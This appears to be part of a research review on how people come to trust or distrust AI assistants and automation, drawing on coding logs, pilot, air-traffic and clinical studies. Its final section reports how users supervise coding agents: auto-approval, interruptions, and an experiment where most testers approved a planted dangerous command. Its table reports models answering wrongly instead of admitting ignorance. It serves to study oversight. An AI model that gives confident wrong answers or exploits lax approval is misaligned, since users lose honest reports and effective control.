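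Logs of developers' activity in their editors show other drawbacks that users may overlook. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs recorded between October 2022 and October 2024 in editors made by the software company JetBrains. They compared 400 developers who used the company's AI assistant at least once a month from April 2024 with 400 who never used it. They also surveyed 62 other developers about how AI had changed their work.

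| | AI users: monthly trend | Non-users: monthly trend | Survey: what rose or fell with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | Productivity: 82% rose, 3% fell |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | Editing of own code: 44% rose, 6% fell |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 | Code quality: 48% rose, 10% fell |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | Use of outside code: 37% rose, 19% fell |
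| Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 | Switching between tasks: 26% rose, 21% fell |

Most respondents noticed that they were more productive, but half reported no change in how often they edited their own code. In the logs, AI users deleted much more over time. Their deletions rose by about one for every six extra characters they typed, compared with one for every ten among non-users. They also left the editor and came back to it more often over time, while non-users did so less.

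The comparison fits METR's finding that developers misjudge how an assistant affects their work, but it is weaker evidence because the survey and the logs covered different people. Developers who chose to use the assistant may have been taking on more work anyway, and typing more doesn't necessarily mean finishing more software.

Some of these problems were still visible in 2026, so developers who distrusted AI code then could point to recent evidence as well as past experience. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The data have no randomised control group, so AI may not have caused all of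 this.

### Trials with consultants and office workers

Experiments in other professions found larger benefits than METR's first trial, even with older models. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Someone who stopped using ChatGPT for that kind of writing in 2023 would probably have been worse off.

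Whether an AI assistant deserves distrust can depend sharply on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as coming up with ideas for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that was over 40% better. The researchers also chose a business problem that they expected the model to get wrong, and there the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

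A consultant who stopped using GPT-4 for problems of the last kind was right, but one who met such a problem first and gave up the model altogether would have lost a great deal. The experiment supports the learning view's claim that selective use is sensible, but the consultants' mistakes suggest that it isn't obvious when to use the model. Many accepted a plausible wrong answer, and people can't learn from an error they don't notice.

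Whether an assistant deserves distrust depends on the user's experience as well as the task. Becker and colleagues cite studies of customer support, professional writing and legal analysis in which less experienced workers tended to gain most from AI. The open-source developers were experts working on code they had known for years, which left less room for an assistant to help. A senior engineer could therefore have good reason to distrust a tool that deserves a new colleague's enthusiasm.

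### How far assistants differ

By late 2026 the models in these trials were long out of date. As recently as April, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on a widely used index of model performance from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. By the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model at 30 points and its successor at 53.

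Current models also differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions from many fields. What it calls the hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

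| Model | Month of report, 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 59% |

Each rate is a share of the questions a model can't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The one with a rate of 4% gives 16 wrong answers, which is under 3% of its answers. A lawyer who looks up facts with the first model has to check everything. The second will often decline to answer, but she can put more trust in the answers it gives.

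A low guessing rate does not make a model better at everything. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate in the table, yet it ranked second on the overall index and first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields that include law, finance and chip design. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it poor at software engineering. A programmer and a lawyer could therefore try the same model and correctly reach opposite conclusions about how well it does their work.

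A judgment about one version of an assistant may not hold for the next. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88% on a test run by Artificial Analysis. The rate fell by 38 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so the older figures may not be exactly comparable. Even so, someone who left Gemini in 2025 because it made things up would be badly mistaken to assume that Argon does so as often.

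Newer versions can also be worse. Four weeks after Argon, Google released Carbon, which scored nine points higher on the index but guessed more often. Huxiu reported that, according to developers, it also produced output two to four times more slowly. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on an index of coding ability, mainly because it was more likely to omit key facts when answering questions about code. Users can end up trusting a tool too much if they assume every update is an improvement, or too little if they ignore updates.

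Experience with one assistant isn't enough to conclude that "AI makes too many mistakes." That may be true of one model, on one kind of task, at the time the user tried it. Many people also use a free version, which may run a weaker model than the ones that testing companies rank. Staff whose employer provides only one assistant may have no chance to find out whether another would suit them better.

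### Whether people revise outdated distrust

Distrust of a tool that has improved should fade if people try it again. On the overreaction view, the hot stove effect may keep them from doing so, and their beliefs about machines may make them more reluctant. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants thought they were better than a statistical model at learning from mistakes. Someone who believes the same of an AI assistant has little reason to expect the next version to be different.

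There is little direct evidence on former users. The Gallup panel's published rates don't separate new users from returning ones. For the JetBrains logs, Sergeyuk and colleagues selected only developers who used the assistant every month for half a year or never used it, which leaves out anyone who tried it, gave up and returned a year later.

Developers in the METR trials became keener on AI during 2025. Early in the year they accepted a ban on using it for half their tasks, but by the end of the year they were much less willing to do so. They had believed that AI was saving them time even in the first trial, so the change doesn't show distrust fading.

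Surveys offer only hints about whether sceptics change their minds. The share of Stack Overflow respondents with an unfavourable view did not fall between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that large numbers of critics did not change their minds, though new critics may have replaced those who did. Some of the North Carolina Skeptics did seem to grow more favourable towards Copilot, but they had access to it every day, unlike people who have cancelled their subscriptions.

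Whether better assistants win people back should also depend on why they left. Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed two developers who had stopped using AI. One complained about the time it took to find the right prompt. That objection may now be outdated, because the METR participant who wrote about the first trial found that later models needed far less guidance. The other developer preferred to take responsibility for their own work instead of trying to understand someone else's solution and convince themselves it was correct. A more accurate assistant would not remove that objection and might not weaken it much.

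It can be worth trying again after leaving an assistant that was slow or unreliable, even if it probably hasn't improved enough to help. Suppose an engineer programs for 20 hours a week. If the tool still slows her down by 19%, she loses 3.8 hours in a week's trial. If it now cuts her time by 18%, she saves 3.6 hours a week, or about 166 hours over a working year of 46 weeks. If she can tell which is true after the first week, the trial is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of that much improvement is more than about 2%.

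METR's first trial suggests that she might not be able to tell whether the assistant makes her faster. If she will feel faster either way and keep the tool for the year, she stands to lose about as much as she might gain, so trying again makes sense only if the chance of improvement is above 51%. This gives people who distrust their own impressions a reason not to try again, even when they know that assistants have changed. It also makes published trials more useful to them than another free month.

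Evidence on what people do when an assistant gets worse is just as scarce. Faults had a lingering effect on trust in Lee's pasteurisation experiments, and the logistics experts disliked frequent changes to their planning system. Both findings suggest that a bad update could do lasting damage. But those operators and experts used specialised systems, whereas most people who dislike a chatbot's new version can switch to a rival within minutes.

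The decline in GPT-6.2 Sol's coding score could be used to test whether developers notice such declines. If they do, they should have used it less for questions about code after the release in November 2026, but about as much as before for other work. Subscription records alone would not show this, because a developer can take her coding questions elsewhere and keep paying OpenAI for the rest. A general fall in use would not be enough to show that developers overreacted, since a price change or a better rival could have the same effect.

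## Long-run evidence from pilots, controllers and clinicians

AI assistants are too new to show how professionals' trust in a tool develops over a decade, but pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors have worked with fallible automation for much longer. Researchers can sometimes compare these professionals' reactions to the automation with later crashes, near misses and missed cancers.

### Fighter pilots and automatic collision avoidance

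According to Air Force Magazine, 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness. Over the years, engineers fitted the F-16 with six warning systems to prevent this. The warnings often came too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flight hour did not change.

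Those pilots may have lost little by ignoring the warnings, since an unconscious pilot can't respond to one. But the unchanged accident rate doesn't prove that the warnings were worthless, because they might have saved some disoriented pilots had those pilots still been listening.

In September 2014 the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply and hands control back to the pilot. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots to the system, which had been in development since at least 1983. Their suspicion was understandable, because a false alarm would wrench the aircraft off course rather than just irritate the pilot,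 as it did with the old systems.

The designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort. Pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the designers set the system to act only when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, by which point an alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up.

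Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests, a display showed when it was about to act, and it pulled up the way they had learned to.

Auto-GCAS saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes a change in pilots' attitudes within weeks. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study and concluded that they generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots remained somewhat sceptical, considered the lives it had saved, and attributed its faults to hardware problems. According to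 the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, Auto-GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

By then, a pilot who routinely switched the system off would have been making a mistake, though interviews can't show how many did. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes a test squadron member who had three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 flying hours. Pilots had complained early on about pull-ups during attacks on ground targets, but Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, had not yet met a colleague who disliked the system.

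Very few pilots have needed saving, so most learned of the system's benefits from other people's stories, which were persuasive because a save is dramatic and the Air Force can confirm it. An engineer who saves ten minutes by using an AI assistant has no comparable story to tell. The hot stove effect is also weaker for a system that runs in the background, as long as pilots who doubt it leave it on.

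The saves could also encourage misuse. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who believed the system would always rescue them might fly more aggressively, and Ho and colleagues found that showing pilots an approaching pull-up could change how they flew.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

The old F-16 warnings seem to have produced a "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms make people respond slowly to true ones or ignore them. Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare enough.

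Conflict-alert software, for example, warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may get too close. Suppose it assesses 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which only 20 would get too close if nobody acted. It detects 95% of those 20 and sounds wrongly for 1% of the rest:

- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alerts: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 84% of the 119 alerts are false. For that share to fall to 47%, the software could give false alerts for only 17 of the 9,980 harmless pairs. Engineers could reduce false alerts by making the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more real conflicts. Auto-GCAS largely avoids this problem by acting so late that, in most harmless cases, the pilot has already pulled up.

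A controller shouldn't ignore alerts merely because most of them are false. At ten seconds each, she can check all 119 in about 20 minutes and find 19 real conflicts, about one per minute. If she would have noticed 18 of those anyway, she spends the 20 minutes to find one more, which is still worthwhile if it prevents a collision.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether false alerts made working controllers ignore true ones. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts and classified 47% as false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft were no more likely to get too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they were watching the radar themselves. They relied on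 the software only as a second check, so they could tolerate its false alerts.

The cry wolf effect may still occur where false alerts are more common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that controllers handling aircraft between airports could regard 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings as nuisances. Their estimates are higher than the 47%, perhaps partly because they considered how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded. An alert about a real conflict can still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with it.

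Experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in one West African system to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed the two genuine ones. Checking all 315 for ten seconds each would have taken less than an hour, but it is hard to stay attentive to an alarm that is true about once every five months, and repairing the software is the better remedy.

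### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for instance because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another that interacts with it. Doctors usually override these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, compared how often doctors overrode alerts with how often reviewers later judged the overrides appropriate.

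| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These ranges are too wide to support a general conclusion about doctors who override alerts. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed with each other, so the variation probably comes mostly from differences between hospitals, alerts and each study's standards.

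*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, found that doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts over three years. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. If that share applied to everyone, each 100 alerts would have led to 40 acceptances, 41 appropriate overrides and 19 inappropriate ones. Only the inappropriate overrides count as disuse. More than a quarter of those in the sample exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a sixth to heart damage.

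If 68% of all the alerts were safe to override, doctors who overrode alerts at random would also have been right 68% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show that the doctors could tell important alerts from unimportant ones. To find out whether they could, reviewers would also need to judge the alerts that the doctors accepted.

An override also doesn't always mean that a doctor ignored the warning. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If these reasons are accurate, most of the doctors kept the prescription but followed the advice. Some may have clicked whichever reason let them continue,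 so only the patients' records could show whether the monitoring took place.

### Two generations of mammography software

Mammography shows how a reasonable opinion of one generation of a tool can be wrong about the next. From the late 1990s, American radiologists adopted computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for its use. But few women who attend screening have cancer. If five in every 1,000 do and the software puts one false mark on the average examination, a radiologist has to dismiss about 200 false marks for each cancer.

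Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared more than 600,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists with or without software that marks suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and gave about as many false alarms either way. The study was not randomised, but it found no sign of the improvement that might have justified the software's cost. Radiologists who paid little attention to the marks were probably no less accurate as a result.

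Newer AI did better in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without AI, and gave no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI support cut the work of reading the X-rays by 44%. Radiologists who refused this system because the old one was useless would have missed cancers they could have found.

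The two studies used different methods in different countries, so their percentages do not show that American radiologists were better than Swedish ones. The Swedish result may also overstate the benefit to patients, because some cancers that screening detects would never have caused harm. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a useful check. It was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

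Radiologists could hardly have learned any of this from their own work. They can learn from experience that the software makes many false marks, but not whether it helps them find more cancers. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, at five cancers per 1,000, sees about 25 cancers. The improvement in the Swedish trial would mean fewer than two extra detections a year, and she might not hear about a cancer she missed until long afterwards.

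### Clinicians who stopped using AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. They resemble general-purpose assistants much more than conflict alerts do. Researchers have begun to count the clinicians who stop using the scribes.

The highest figure comes from *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 598 general practitioners (GPs). Two American studies used records from the software instead of a survey. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) covers the first two and a half months after Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers clinicians in 14 emergency departments about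 a year after a scribe was introduced.

| Study | Had used a scribe | No longer using it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derksen and colleagues | 376 | 136 | 36% |
| Wright and colleagues | 1,223 | 191 (not in the last 30 days) | 16% |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | 222 | 20 | 9% |

These shares measure different things. A Vanderbilt doctor who sees few patients might go 30 days without using the scribe but have no intention of giving it up. The British GPs chose to answer an online survey, and were younger and more often male than GPs in general.

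The GPs who had stopped had done so 6.6 months earlier on average. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share of the 136 |
|---|---|
| The practice did not support AI scribes | 32% |
| Medicolegal and liability issues | 28% |
| The scribe was no longer available | 18% |
| Concerns about using AI scribes | 15% |
| High cost | 15% |
| Too little benefit | 10% |
| An official request to stop | 9% |
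| Negative media reports | 4% |

At most 24% of these GPs gave general concerns or too little benefit as a reason. Errors may also explain some of the worries about liability, because NHS England told GPs in June 2025 that individual users or their practices were liable. But many GPs stopped for reasons largely outside their control. Only 28% of those who stopped had a scribe built into their computer system, compared with 55% of current users, so those who stopped may also have found scribes more work to use.

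Of the former users, 65% intended to use a scribe again, 29% were unsure and 6% did not intend to. This is some of the best available evidence on whether people who stop using an AI tool would return to it, though many who intend to return may never do so. It may also be a poor guide to people who left because of errors, since a GP who stopped because their practice withdrew its support has no bad experience to overcome.

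Quality seems to have mattered more elsewhere. At Vanderbilt, clinicians who gave up the scribe or used it little complained that its notes were wordy or contained errors, or that editing them took longer than their existing method. Some thought it could not handle patients with many complex problems. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reports that some primary care staff in an English pilot stopped using the scribe because of inaccuracies, limited functions and difficulty changing its prompts and templates.

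Whether they were right depends on how much time the scribe saved them. Clinicians in the emergency departments spent about as long editing AI notes as they did on their own, but finished the AI notes earlier. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reported that physicians in one medical group who were heavy users of a scribe saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or 68 minutes over a five-day week. Most participants believed they were saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two measures covered different people and different working hours, but the gap resembles the one METR found among programmers.

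Average savings can also hide large differences between users. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that 21% of the 8,581 clinicians studied by Rotenstein and colleagues adopted an AI scribe. According to RheumNow, only 32% of users relied on it for more than half of their visits, and these users had three times the reduction in documentation time. Using the scribe more may have saved them more time, or they may have used it more because it suited their work. If the second explanation is right, doctors whose work it did not suit had good reason to stop using it.

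Other clinicians used scribes more as they gained experience. In the first year of the emergency department study, the typical user wrote 16% of their notes with AI. By early 2026, 77% of active users wrote more than 40% of their notes with AI. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that clinicians may gradually have learned which patients the scribe suited, though they could not test this with their data.

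Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, report a similar rise among 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network. The average physician made about 20 notes with the AI scribe in the first month and nearly 80 a month after a year. Almost everyone had tried the scribe within 14 months. That figure includes anyone who made only one note, but physicians used the scribe in 71% of the months for which the researchers had data.

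Physicians in this network kept an AI note from just 29% of sessions. They left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged in those notes, but this doesn't show a high level of trust in the AI overall, because it excludes the notes they didn't keep. Experienced users kept more notes and changed less of the text. They may have learned to speak in a way that produced better notes, or checked less carefully.

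Clinicians have been less enthusiastic about tools that draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was low in real clinics and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. In a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians started from the AI draft 58% of the time, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. They wrote faster when they could use the draft, but reading it took as much time as they saved. These are rates of use per message, so they can't show how many clinicians gave up drafting tools altogether. A clinician who rejects most drafts may simply find it quicker to write her own.

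### From specialised tools to general assistants

Unlike AI assistants, Auto-GCAS changed little from month to month, so pilots had time to learn how it behaved. Scribes fall somewhere in between. Abridge, which makes the scribe studied by Aslim and colleagues, does not let its models learn automatically from doctors' edits. Before it releases a new model, clinicians compare the model's notes with those of the current one without knowing which is which. Such checks make a tool more predictable, but they can delay improvements. In the English pilot, the supplier had to validate and test changes to prompts and templates, and the delays added to users' frustration.

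A narrow task is easier to learn about than an open one. A pilot mainly needs to know whether Auto-GCAS will pull up when it should and not interfere otherwise. Its designers could measure how late a pull-up pilots would accept, but nobody can measure in advance how many errors users will tolerate across everything they might ask a chatbot to do. Even software with one purpose can deserve different levels of trust for different warnings, as the drug alerts show. But the base-rate calculation also applies to general assistants whenever they search for something rare. An engineer who asks one to look for security flaws in sound code should expect mostly false alarms, even from a good model.

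Users can also learn faster when they soon find out whether a tool was right. A pilot feels an unnecessary pull-up at once, and a doctor can compare a scribe's note with a conversation she has just had, but a radiologist may wait a year or more to learn that she missed a cancer. Users of a general-purpose assistant get both fast and slow feedback. If the assistant's code fails a test, the engineer knows within seconds, but she may not discover for months that the code is hard to maintain. Her experience is therefore a better guide to whether the assistant's code runs than to whether she should build on it.

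## Who stops, who stays and who checks the output

An engineer who stops using an AI assistant after losing a day to its faulty code has probably become better at spotting its errors. If people like her leave and less critical users stay, more of the assistant's errors may go unnoticed. This concern assumes both that critical users are more likely than others to stop and that the people who stay do little checking, though either could be true without the other.

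### People who never started

A comparison of users with non-users can't show who stopped, because the non-users include people who never started. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, for example, experienced developers were less likely than newer ones to use AI. They may have been less likely to start, or equally likely to start but more likely to stop. The difference matters because only people who stopped can have left over errors they saw.

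The same problem affects research on what people know about AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) generally found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite, including all 36 executives whom the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company.

In one study, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI, then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Ratings were 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, so a student with 21 correct answers would typically score about a third of a point below one with 14. The ratings reflected carelessness as well as willingness to use the chatbot, because students who would check its facts before submitting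 its text scored 4 and those who wouldn't scored 5.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to awe. People who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem, and this makes them keener to use it. Better-informed people were less keen even though they thought AI more capable and feared it less. In the last study, which had 1,006 participants, the better-informed were instead keener to use AI for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities. Some professional uses, such as calculations, may be closer to those tasks.

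Only one of the seven studies measured past use of real products, by asking 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed their answers and found that the pattern came mainly from image generators, website design services, productivity tools and health apps. For each standard deviation of extra knowledge, the odds that a person had used one of these tools were 32% lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same characteristics as the original study, better-informed people reported using writing assistants significantly less often. The result for writing assistants, the tools most like professionals' assistants, therefore depends on the choice of adjustments,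 unlike the result for the other four kinds.

Neither analysis measures whether people stopped using AI. Someone who gave up ChatGPT a year before the survey would answer "never", as would someone who had never opened it. The studies give some reason to think that people who know more about AI are slower to take up certain tools, but no evidence that they are quicker to stop using them.

### Who gives up when a tool fails

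Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show which users persist when it runs into trouble. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, classify about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

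Novices abandoned 19% of sessions that hit trouble, such as an error or a failed test, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Experts reached a verified success in 15% of troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Correcting Claude was one of the signs of expertise, so the users who noticed its errors seem to have been the ones who carried on.

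This result is partly circular. A user who gives up after two messages has little chance to show expertise, so Claude may have rated some people as novices because they gave up. Abandoning a session is also different from leaving the tool, since a novice who gives up might try again an hour later, and an expert might finish a session and then cancel her subscription. But experts do have more reason to come back. Across all sessions, users whom Claude rated intermediate or higher reached a verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

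Gallup's panel, the North Carolina pilot and the survey of British GPs relate stopping or disappointment to earlier use, attitude and working conditions. None of them measured how carefully people had checked the output, so they don't show that critical users are the ones who leave.

### Who says they check

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically, for example by setting a clear goal, refining a prompt or checking the answer against another source. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

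This gives some support to the worry about oversight. In the pasteurisation experiments of the 1990s, operators tended to switch automation off when they trusted themselves more than the machine. In the survey, these same attitudes went with critical thinking. Careful checkers may therefore be more likely to stop using AI, but this is an inference from two groups in very different settings. The survey can't test it because it included only people who used AI at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

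The survey is also limited because it relies on self-reports, and people can't report accepting a wrong answer if they never noticed it was wrong. Lee and colleagues asked about actions that signal critical thinking because people find it hard to observe the thinking itself. They first gave participants examples, such as verifying a piece of code, which made the question clearer but may also have hinted at what a good worker would answer.

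Less checking isn't always a fault. A worker may be confident in the AI because it has always done a particular task well, and checking less could then be a sign of good calibration. Some of the reasons participants gave for not thinking critically had little to do with trust, such as being short of time or knowing too little about the subject to improve the AI's answer.

Some surveys from 2026 are better evidence of workers' confidence than of how often they check AI output. WalkMe, which sells AI software to companies, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working American adults. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports that 90% felt confident using AI but only 25% said it works on the first try. Half had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. WalkMe's chief executive considers the workers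 overconfident, and his company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the figures imply that at least 65% were confident without saying that AI works on the first try. These people may be confident that they can get a usable result after a few attempts, which would be hard to do without looking at the output.

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey doesn't show how many developers who trust easily verifiable output actually check it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, comes closer to measuring behaviour. Developers who found monitoring an agent and handling its interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. The study doesn't establish which came first, but people may check less because supervision tires them, even if they trust the tool no more than before.

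These developers wanted to keep some control. When the researchers asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what an agent can do, ways to see what it is doing, or ways to undo it. One developer wanted to set such limits "without having to supervise every action".

### How supervision changes with experience

Logs record what users do, which may differ from what they report. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after 50% of prompts. Most of these responses were corrections sent after the agent had finished. People who left all the code writing to the agent pushed back about as often as those who wrote some themselves. These users were not passive, but some may have sent corrections only because the program crashed, without having read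 the code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users changed the way they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless users chose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

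These figures could mean that users become complacent. Someone who approves everything in advance will see a mistake in progress only if she is watching, and more than 90% of turns ran without an interruption. In a sample of 500,000, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions that supplied context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%, a small increase compared with the doubling of fully automatic sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes this more sceptical view, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

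Anthropic thinks that users are supervising more efficiently. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the rise in interruptions is a sign that experienced users are still paying attention.

Whether the change weakens supervision depends partly on how effective the individual approvals were. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not that the researchers would replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

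People approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% were safe. The experiment is better evidence of carelessness because every planted command was dangerous. People who stop approving actions one by one may therefore lose a check that barely worked. People seem to review larger decisions more carefully, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes. However, Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most manual approvals with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code.

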